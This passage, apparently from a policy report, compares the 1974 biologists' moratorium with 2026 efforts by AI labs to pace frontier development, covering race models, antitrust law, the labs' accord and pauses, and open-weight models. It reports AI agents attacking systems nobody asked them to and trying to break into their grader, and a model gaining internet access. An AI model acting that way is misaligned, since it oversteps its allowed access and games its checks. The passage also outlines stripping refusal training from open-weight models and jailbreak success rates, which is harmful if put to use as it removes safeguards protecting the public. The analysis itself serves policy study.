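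The result about knowledge suggests that AI labs could become less careful if they were as open with one another as the biologists were. A lab that learned a rival was only weeks behind might cut short its safety testing. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. The teams in their model choose a level of safety once and can't respond to what the others do, so the model can't show how openness might help.

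Openness looks better when firms can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If either firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is constant, it is worthwhile for both firms to keep pace with safety research when the yearly risk is at least as large as the profit growth they give up by doing so. For example, if racing would make each firm's profits grow ten percentage points a year faster, the risk would have to be at least about 10% a year. When the risk is high enough, a firm would rather slow down even if its rival always races. At intermediate levels, the firms might pace or race depending on what each expects of the other, though both would be better off if both paced.

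Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain in this model. If firms can see only the AI models that their rivals have released, a firm that cheats can build a lead before the others react. At intermediate risk, pacing then works only if the delay between building an AI model and releasing it is short enough. In *Racing to Ruin (2026)*, two firms that immediately see each other's decisions to stop never go beyond a certain level of capability, because each knows that if it stops there, the other will too.

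These models are more compatible than they seem because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Knowing how capable a rival is can make a race worse when there is no agreement, but an agreement is easier to maintain if each lab knows whether its rivals are still developing new AI models. Independent evaluators could check whether a lab has stopped development without revealing the lab's capabilities.

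*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the effect of adding competitors when AI increasingly automates its own development. With two labs, each devotes 11% of its computing power to making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three labs, each devotes 50%, and the chance is 75%. With four, each devotes 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance is 81%. Each lab bears only a share of the danger it creates, and that share shrinks as more labs join. Each lab also has more rivals whose customers it could win by arriving early.

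In Gan's model, a common rule for all three labs lowers the chance of catastrophe more than removing one lab does. The chance would be 6% under the rule, compared with 53% if one lab disappeared and the other two raced. If only one lab slowed to the pace of the rule, the chance would be 57%. These percentages are illustrative, since Gan took a 75% figure from another group's scenario and chose the strength of competition so that three labs would race at an assumed speed.

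Even a small group will often have a member that is falling behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)* tested how people behave in that position. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money immediately, but raised the risk of a setback for anyone who went on to win or tie. Players who fell behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If a pause froze the current ranking, the lowest-ranked developer would have the most reason to break the pause.

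### When restraint is illegal

The theory of how small groups hold back is largely a theory of cartels, and American law tries to stop cartels. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts automatically condemn agreements among rivals to fix prices, limit output or divide up a market. A company can be fined $100 million or more, executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

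It is uncertain which approach a court would take to an AI pause. The companies might argue that they were not limiting output, because they would still be selling their current models. But the government has previously objected to agreements to delay a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled by promising not to do so.

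Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. An engineers' society forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), holding that rivals cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The case for a joint AI pause is very similar, because it relies on the claim that competition between AI developers endangers the public.

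Antitrust law still allows much safety work. Any lab may slow down on its own. Rivals may jointly develop safety tests, share information about threats and set technical standards, as long as the arrangement is no broader than necessary and isn't used to coordinate prices or release dates. Gan notes that the federal National Cooperative Research and Production Act ensures that courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standards bodies. Companies may also jointly ask Congress to restrict them all, and obeying the resulting law would not be a conspiracy.

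Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. General guidance is scarce. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, notes that the government has withdrawn the guidelines it issued in 2000 on collaboration among competitors. In February 2026 the government asked for comments on whether to issue new ones. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that the acting head of the department's antitrust division wanted a strong AI industry but warned companies about unlawful collaboration and information sharing.

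For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether AI companies should have special protection if they agreed to slow down for safety. Most opposed an exemption, although many wanted clearer guidance. One pointed out that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that suppress competition. Another doubted that *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) allows the authorities to weigh safety against competition.

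A lawsuit filed in California on 18 September 2026 is already testing the question. Four people who pay for AI chatbots are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so made subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. To win, they will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, since executives may separately endorse the same idea in public. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption but have not won over the administration.

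Having fewer companies makes the antitrust problem worse. A pact among three companies that dominate a market threatens competition more than a pact among three of thirty, and it is easier to enforce. An effective pause would also require the companies to monitor one another and punish cheating, as cartels do. The biologists who wrote the 1974 letter competed for scientific credit rather than customers, so they did not have to worry about antitrust law.

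### Physicists, flu researchers and mirror life

Antitrust law was no obstacle in three other attempts at restraint by small groups of scientists, and the smallest group had the worst result. In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. If the splitting atom released more neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Three teams were well placed to find out. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard each led one at Columbia University in New York, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie led the third in Paris. Szilard asked the others not to publish such results, to keep them from Nazi Germany.

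Fermi disliked the idea of keeping results secret but went along with it. Joliot-Curie's team published in March that splitting uranium atoms released neutrons. In April it turned down an appeal to keep further results secret, arguing that the request came too late because news of related American work had already reached the press. The Columbia teams then published as well. Within days of a second French paper, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about the possibility of nuclear explosives.

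Joliot-Curie's refusal alone defeated Szilard's plan, as Mancur Olson's argument about holdouts would suggest. The case also resembles the game in which a player who cheats keeps the gains. The first team to publish a discovery gets the credit permanently, and publication can't be undone, so Szilard had nothing to threaten Joliot-Curie with.

A second attempt in 1940 went better. The war had begun, and the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on uranium to a committee that could hold back the sensitive ones. Authors mostly cooperated. They shared a fear of Germany, and journals could protect an author's claim to a discovery by recording when they received the paper. Breit also needed editors to agree more than he needed every physicist to. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reports that Grace, in a case study, considered Szilard's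 efforts a limited or ambiguous success at best, though they probably contributed to the later censorship.

Influenza researchers managed a longer halt. By late 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, and the experiments caused an outcry. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would pause research that might make the virus spread more easily among mammals.

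The signatories promised to stop for 60 days but waited about a year while governments worked out safety rules. No signatory is known to have broken the promise. The two leading teams had already done their most important experiments, and journals published the results during the pause, so neither lost its lead. The researchers also relied heavily on public money, and many feared that governments would impose something stricter if the experiments continued. When the signatories ended the pause in January 2013, those with American funding still had to wait for new rules. In 2014 the US government suspended funding for similar experiments, and that halt lasted three years.

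The mirror-life scientists acted much earlier in their technology's development. Many molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect it, so it might spread unchecked through people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create such bacteria unless strong evidence showed they would be safe, and they asked funders not to support attempts. They did not ask chemists to give up mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines.

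Some of the 38 had worked towards mirror cells, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up her research on them. No one is known to have defied the warning, but nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in 2024 anyway, and the scientists thought it would take at least another decade. They also gave up very little, because mirror bacteria had no obvious commercial use and could have killed the people who made them. A frontier developer that joined a pause would be giving up a product it could probably build within months and sell for billions of dollars.

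## What happened when the leading labs called for a slowdown in 2026?

The second half of 2026 is the closest thing so far to a direct test of the comparison with 1974. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for ways to slow AI development, and in September the leaders of rival labs publicly said it should slow. By early December, the labs had accepted some outside checks and OpenAI had twice stopped part of its training, but the labs had not agreed on any limit to the speed of development.

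### A letter to Washington

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,171 signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They thought competition kept any single company or country from slowing down, and that nobody yet had the tools for a coordinated slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

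Many of the signatories ran research at the leading labs. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, also signed. Nobody from SpaceXAI is among the first twenty names on the list.

The signatories resembled those of the 1974 letter in seniority, but they made a different request. Berg's committee named two classes of experiment and asked other scientists to join its members in deferring them. The AI employees named no work that anyone should stop and did not promise to stop any themselves. They asked a government for the option of slowing down later. Leo Gao of OpenAI explained why in a comment beside his signature, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now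 chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped that labs would start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

### Nine hours in September

Amodei went further two months later, on 12 September, just after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the program that was grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over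 much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for the others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law makes agreement difficult.
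3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei said pacing meant that companies would take enough time to make each model safe and outsiders would confirm that they had. He stressed that it did not mean halting training. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because models were then too weak to show the dangerous behaviour that researchers needed to study. Now he believed an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. The biologists of 1974 had wanted their halt mainly to meet and agree on precautions, which took seven months.

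The leaders of the other labs responded the same day, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Dario Amodei published at 10 a.m., and Elon Musk wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

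Four people can agree quickly, and the four AI executives did so in nine hours. Berg's committee took about three months to get from its meeting to its published letter, but it spent much of that time settling the wording and bringing in the people it was asking to stop, whereas the executives endorsed the general direction of an essay. Hassabis is the only one of the four who does not run his company.

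They had also not said how anyone would recognise a slowdown. Altman later explained that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). He said that safety measures such as monitoring slowed development significantly and that the delay was worth accepting. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how fast it would otherwise have gone, so outsiders can't check whether it has slowed down. In 1974, by contrast, biologists could tell from the committee's letter which experiments to put off.

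The plan's first step was specific enough to check, and it made the most progress. Altman called resident evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. ABC News reported that he also said his company could work on safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. The second step was harder. Amodei had warned that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult, and six days after his essay the four AI subscribers filed their antitrust suit.

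### A dare and a refusal

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, doubted that the labs meant it. Late on 12 September he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt to get rules that favoured the labs) or a stunt before the November elections.

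The challenge was partly fair, since nothing prevented either company from slowing down that week. But it ignored the reason Gao had given in July. In a prisoner's dilemma, even a lab that wants everyone to slow down may refuse to go first, so a refusal would not prove that the labs were insincere. However, outsiders trying to judge the labs' statements could not tell such a refusal from an insincere one.

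Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown four days after the essay. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes him as writing that every lab already had the "responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace and could act on its own. He said companies faced significant liability if their models caused harm. He also said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safer, and added, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." He suggested that labs devote most of their compute to serving users instead of racing to build AI that improves itself.

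The Muse delay supports Zuckerberg's claim that a company can hold back a product without an agreement. His argument about incentives is weaker. Liability deters a company from causing harm it would have to pay for, but the damage Amodei described could exceed what most companies could pay, and a court might struggle to trace it to one developer. A lab in a race also has to weigh possible lawsuits against the near certainty of losing customers if it delays.

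Some of Zuckerberg's employees had been more willing. Besides Zhao, the July signatories from Meta included Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research, and Summer Yue, the director of alignment and risk. They had asked for tools to slow AI down, not a slowdown itself, so they did not strictly contradict him. But their signatures did not commit Meta to anything, because Zuckerberg controls the company.

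Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, was even less interested in slowing down. He had said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can", according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Nvidia sells chips to these companies, and its sales would suffer if they slowed down.

### The White House accord

Seventeen days after the essay, supporters and opponents of pacing signed the same document. On 29 September Trump hosted the industry's leaders at the White House, where they agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. The six company signatories were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. As Mascellino describes it, companies that train frontier models should set up four layers of control:

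1. Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. These should cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and companies should make sure that their models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
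4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all of these people and see that the company acts on them.

None of the four layers limits speed. A company could satisfy all of them and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed, if it monitored the model carefully. The accord also has no penalties and created no new legal requirements.

Some of the layers may be weaker in practice than on paper. A company could satisfy the third layer by hiring an ordinary auditor, without giving anyone the access to offices and computers that Amodei had proposed. At Meta, the directors on the fourth layer's committee would owe their seats to Zuckerberg.

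The accord set no speed limit, which is probably why Zuckerberg and Huang could sign it. Berg's committee made a similar compromise in 1974, when it asked scientists only to think carefully about the experiments it had the weakest case against. But the committee still asked them to stop two other classes of experiment. The accord left out everything in Amodei's second step that would have slowed a company down, except the safety checks, which take time.

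The signatories agreed to keep meeting to set standards and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks, who had issued the dare two weeks earlier, now said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

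Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the companies were busy with other things that day. OpenAI presented new products meant to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant. During Altman's speech, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had disregarded safety concerns raised inside the company months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. In a leaked share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

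Altman had told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. This is one of the few times a lab has given up something valuable and cited safety as the reason. The sacrifice was limited, because OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors instead.

### OpenAI stops twice

OpenAI had also stopped some of its training when Brockman signed the accord. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, the company said it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Work resumed on 1 October. OpenAI had already announced one pause on 18 August, a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, according to the Axios article *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*.

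These pauses were the clearest acts of restraint by any frontier developer in 2026. They resemble Berg's decision in 1971 more than the moratorium of 1974. Berg put off one of his own experiments because of a particular hazard, without requiring anything of other laboratories. OpenAI did much the same, then resumed after changing how it worked. It now runs frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test whether they could get out. Before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release, OpenAI requires a review and a written safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the model is safe enough.

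OpenAI still had one of the three best public models in mid-November, after stopping for eleven days. It could keep selling its existing models during the pause, and it presented its new products in the middle of it. This suggests that a short pause harms a leading lab less than its executives might fear. It is weak evidence about a seven-month pause, during which customers would have time to notice that a rival's models had become better.

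OpenAI also built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which would help with a longer pause. If the leading labs agreed to stop together, OpenAI could comply almost at once, but its rivals would still need evaluators to confirm that it had.

### Amodei's sequel and the Paris Call

By November, Amodei was looking more to legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, resident evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing. He reported that, besides hosting evaluators, Anthropic had taken other first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

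He also ruled out a halt more firmly than before, calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI would bring great benefits, and that companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the last of these. So although he wrote the year's most detailed plan for slowing down, he does not want to do what the biologists did, which was to stop certain work altogether until they had agreed on precautions.

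Amodei prefers what he calls a race to the top, in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it to avoid losing staff and customers. He wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Resident evaluators could spread this way. Altman promised them within days, and a company that copies a rival's evaluators loses little time and becomes more attractive to cautious recruits. A slower pace is harder to spread, because a company that slows down to match a rival gives every other competitor a chance to overtake both.

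The labs' next joint commitment was also mild. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's November article *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* noted that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

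Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the Paris Call. It therefore lacked at least two of the five developers that had signed the White House accord, even though it asked for less than Amodei's plan. It also lacked the governments with the most influence over chips and frontier developers.

### Did progress slow?

Frontier developers released many models in the three months after the essay. Their own announcements and the tests by Artificial Analysis give this partial list:

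| Developer | Model | When |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | October |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, for selected users | 28 October |
| Mistral | Large 4, as an open-weight model | late October |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | November |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | by mid-November |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November |
| Amazon | Ergo | 1 December |

Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, and Artificial Analysis observed that the company was still speeding up its releases. Musk also still wanted to win. On 10 November, two months after writing that Amodei was right, he predicted that his company's Grok 5 would pass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, as International Business Times UK reported that month.

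The labs that endorsed pacing did not hold back their finished models for long, but a list of releases can't show whether training slowed. Developers had probably begun work on most of these models before 12 September, so a decision to slow down that week might not affect releases until 2027.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is better evidence about the underlying pace of progress. METR estimated that in October the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for progress sped up by AI. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current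 ones.

A lab whose progress has doubled in speed would have to stop for half the time to return to its earlier average pace. That would mean stopping for 42 of the 84 days between 12 September and 5 December. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. If its progress had sped up as much as Anthropic's and it did nothing to catch up afterwards, it would still have made as much progress in those 84 days as it used to make in 146.

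Nobody has published evidence that any leading lab was advancing more slowly in November than in August, and METR's estimate suggests that progress sped up. This doesn't prove that the labs broke their word, because they had promised to go more slowly than they otherwise would. The new safety checks must have taken some time, and progress might have been even faster without them.

### Secrets about codes

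Narrower restraint was easier to achieve. In late November and early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide how to handle discoveries that could help people break codes. Much of modern cryptography relies on mathematical problems that no one knows how to solve quickly, so an AI model that finds a quicker method may also have found a way to read other people's messages.

Anthropic published some of its results openly, including four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to withstand quantum computers, which it released on 30 November. One described a new attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack did not break the American standards, but the group expected the method to improve.

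Other discoveries stayed secret. The two labs had told the US government about weaknesses they had found. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* reported that in the same week American officials urged organisations to replace their older codes faster, because of unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. The New York Times then reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both labs to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

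The labs responded on 5 December with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause in the research.

Conditions for a halt were very favorable. Only two companies had to agree, the hazard was specific, and a powerful government agency had reportedly asked them to stop. The companies agreed to keep their discoveries secret, but they did not publicly agree to stop looking for more. Gregory Breit made a similar arrangement in 1940 with American physicists, who kept studying uranium but withheld their papers. Secrecy probably also sets the labs back less than stopping would, since a lab can still learn from a discovery it keeps to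 itself.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed any slowing of this research. She favoured disclosing weaknesses carefully, but argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) that nobody could assume knowledge of them would stay inside one country or a few labs. If others will find the same weaknesses anyway, a pause by the leading labs leaves defenders with less time to replace their codes.

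Her argument is strong for cryptography, where finding a weakness first lets engineers switch to another code. Being first may not help as much with other dangers. A lab that builds an uncontrollable AI model a few months before anyone else has not necessarily learned how to protect people from the next one. Her argument also depends on how soon others could make the same discoveries. The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December, but Anthropic made its lattice discoveries with an internal model, which may be further ahead of anything outside the leading labs.

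### Should the labs set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei's essay, Karpf objected to an industry pacing itself, especially when the leading company proposed it. A common speed limit would suit whichever company was ahead when it began, and the companies would judge their own compliance.

Some evidence from the autumn supports him. If The New York Times was right about the warnings inside OpenAI, the company's executives overruled the people best placed to see the danger. Anthropic has been more open than most labs, yet METR concluded in November that the company's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating its research. In both cases, the company's judgement favoured carrying on.

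The labs largely replied that they agreed. The July signatories had written to a government, and Amodei asked governments to require every frontier developer to accept resident evaluators. He also argued that society must have a say in how AI is used and that pacing would give it time to deliberate. Altman welcomed a federal framework for safety. Days before the essay appeared, OpenAI had called for mandatory national requirements, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would support international rules on when development should slow or stop.

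This reply would be more convincing if the government had wanted to set the pace. The administration preferred voluntary promises, so the labs gave up little in the short run by asking it to do so. They could sincerely want regulation and still benefit from its absence. Karpf's objection therefore applies less to Amodei's original plan than to what remained of it by October, which was companies checking themselves with help from evaluators they had chosen.

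People outside the industry were also demanding a slowdown, and some wanted a much stricter one than the labs did. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz thought the labs' announcement might be their only way to avoid a crackdown on other people's terms. In October, *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow down AI. The biologists of 1974 faced less such pressure because most of the public had not yet heard of recombinant DNA.

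### What the biologists had

The labs had several of Berg's advantages. A few well-known people led the field, most of them had known one another for years, and any one of them could start a discussion that reached all the others in a day. They also had a stronger reason to act, because by September OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported incidents in which their models got into systems outside their tests, whereas the biologists feared accidents that had never happened. Resident evaluators may eventually give the labs a way to check on one another that the biologists never had.

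The AI labs had no list of things to stop doing, and they set neither a limit nor a date. The 1974 letter had told each biology laboratory which experiments to put off, and everyone expected a conference within a year to reconsider. The AI labs also had no equivalent of the NIH, whose director promised at once to act on the biologists' letter. Trump told the companies to police themselves. When Cohen threatened to write a rival letter, Berg won him over without dropping the request to stop the riskiest experiments, but nobody found a way to bring Zuckerberg in without giving up the slowdown.

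It may be too early to call the attempt a failure. The biologists took thirteen months to get from Boyer's talk at the Gordon Conference to the moratorium, and only twelve weeks separate Amodei's essay from the joint statement on cryptography. The accord's regular meetings could still produce a limit. But for most of those thirteen months only a few laboratories were doing recombinant DNA research, and the field's leaders could take their time. At the rate METR estimated for Anthropic, the company would make as much progress in thirteen months as it used to make in more than two years.

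## What do open weights do to the number of actors?

None of the promises that the leading labs made in 2026 applied to models that other people had already downloaded. On 4 November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a model that Anthropic had released two months earlier. Whether such releases increase the number of actors who would have to join a pause depends on what people can do with the weights. Published weights help people run and modify a frontier model far more than they help them train the next one.

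### Running, modifying and training

A small company can afford to run even the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters, according to Franzen. At one byte each, they take up three terabytes, which just fits in the memory of three servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each. Renting the servers would cost $72 an hour at the $3 per chip per hour assumed earlier. Small models need much less hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models that can run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

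Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to use than closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, tested models on attacking a simulated corporate network. One long attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek did not get as far.

People who have a model's weights can also modify it by training it further on their own examples. A hobbyist can do this on a small scale, and a company with many chips can do much more. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 "uses the same base model as GLM-5.2" and owes every gain to further training. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after releasing GLM-5.2, whose licence allowed any other company to try improving it the same way. A halt that applied only to models trained from scratch would not have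 covered GLM-5.3.

Downloading a model helps much less with training a more capable one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the recipe for its training data. A newcomer would still need that data, chips, and people who know how to run training experiments.

A biologist who received the enzyme EcoRI and the plasmid pSC101 in 1974 could do the recombinant DNA experiments that the moratorium covered, but a company that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can't train a better model unless it already has most of what a frontier developer needs. Open weights therefore add few developers to the seven or so whose agreement a pause would require. They greatly increase the number of people who could misuse the models that exist when the pause begins.

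### Why nobody can recall a release

The developer of a closed model can watch how people use it, block dangerous requests, ban customers and withdraw the model. A developer who publishes the weights loses all these powers for good, as AISI points out, because people can copy the file, pass it on and run it on private machines.

Cohen had a similar problem once his plasmid left his laboratory, but he knew whom he had sent it to and had their written promises. The developer of an open-weight model usually has neither a list of recipients nor their promises. Copying is also faster. A three-terabyte file takes less than seven hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and the recipient needs no laboratory skills to copy it again. A criminal group could have obtained and run GLM-5.2 the same way the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did when testing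 it. CAISI downloaded the weights from a public website and ran the model on its own cloud servers, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

After release, the main remaining safeguard is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests, and users can remove it. One method compares the network's internal activity when it refuses with its activity when it complies, then edits the parameters to suppress the difference. Often this isn't necessary. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop a working exploit, meaning a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, and never worked on Claude with its safeguards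 on. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 point the same way.

Developers who publish weights therefore have to take precautions before release, and some do. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, and KrASIA described a delay of about two weeks for further checks. Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company measured the model's ability to write exploits and reduced that ability before releasing the weights. This is probably harder to undo than a trained refusal, because a user would have to teach the model the missing skill, but someone with enough examples might manage it.

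### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most estimates of the gap use a method similar to Raschka's, counting back to when a closed model first reached the open model's score, but they still range from three to eight months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, gives one of the longer estimates, for cybersecurity.

| Source | What it measured | Gap |
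|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability of the best open-weight model, averaged over January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of the tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | General ability of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | about 6 months |
| CAISI | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 | about 8 months |
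| AISI | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Some of the variation comes from the date on which the gap is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at release in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release in 2025.

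The size of the gap also depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch AI recalculated its index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This standard is generous, and if the open-weight model had to score higher on the best estimate instead, the average gap would be six months.

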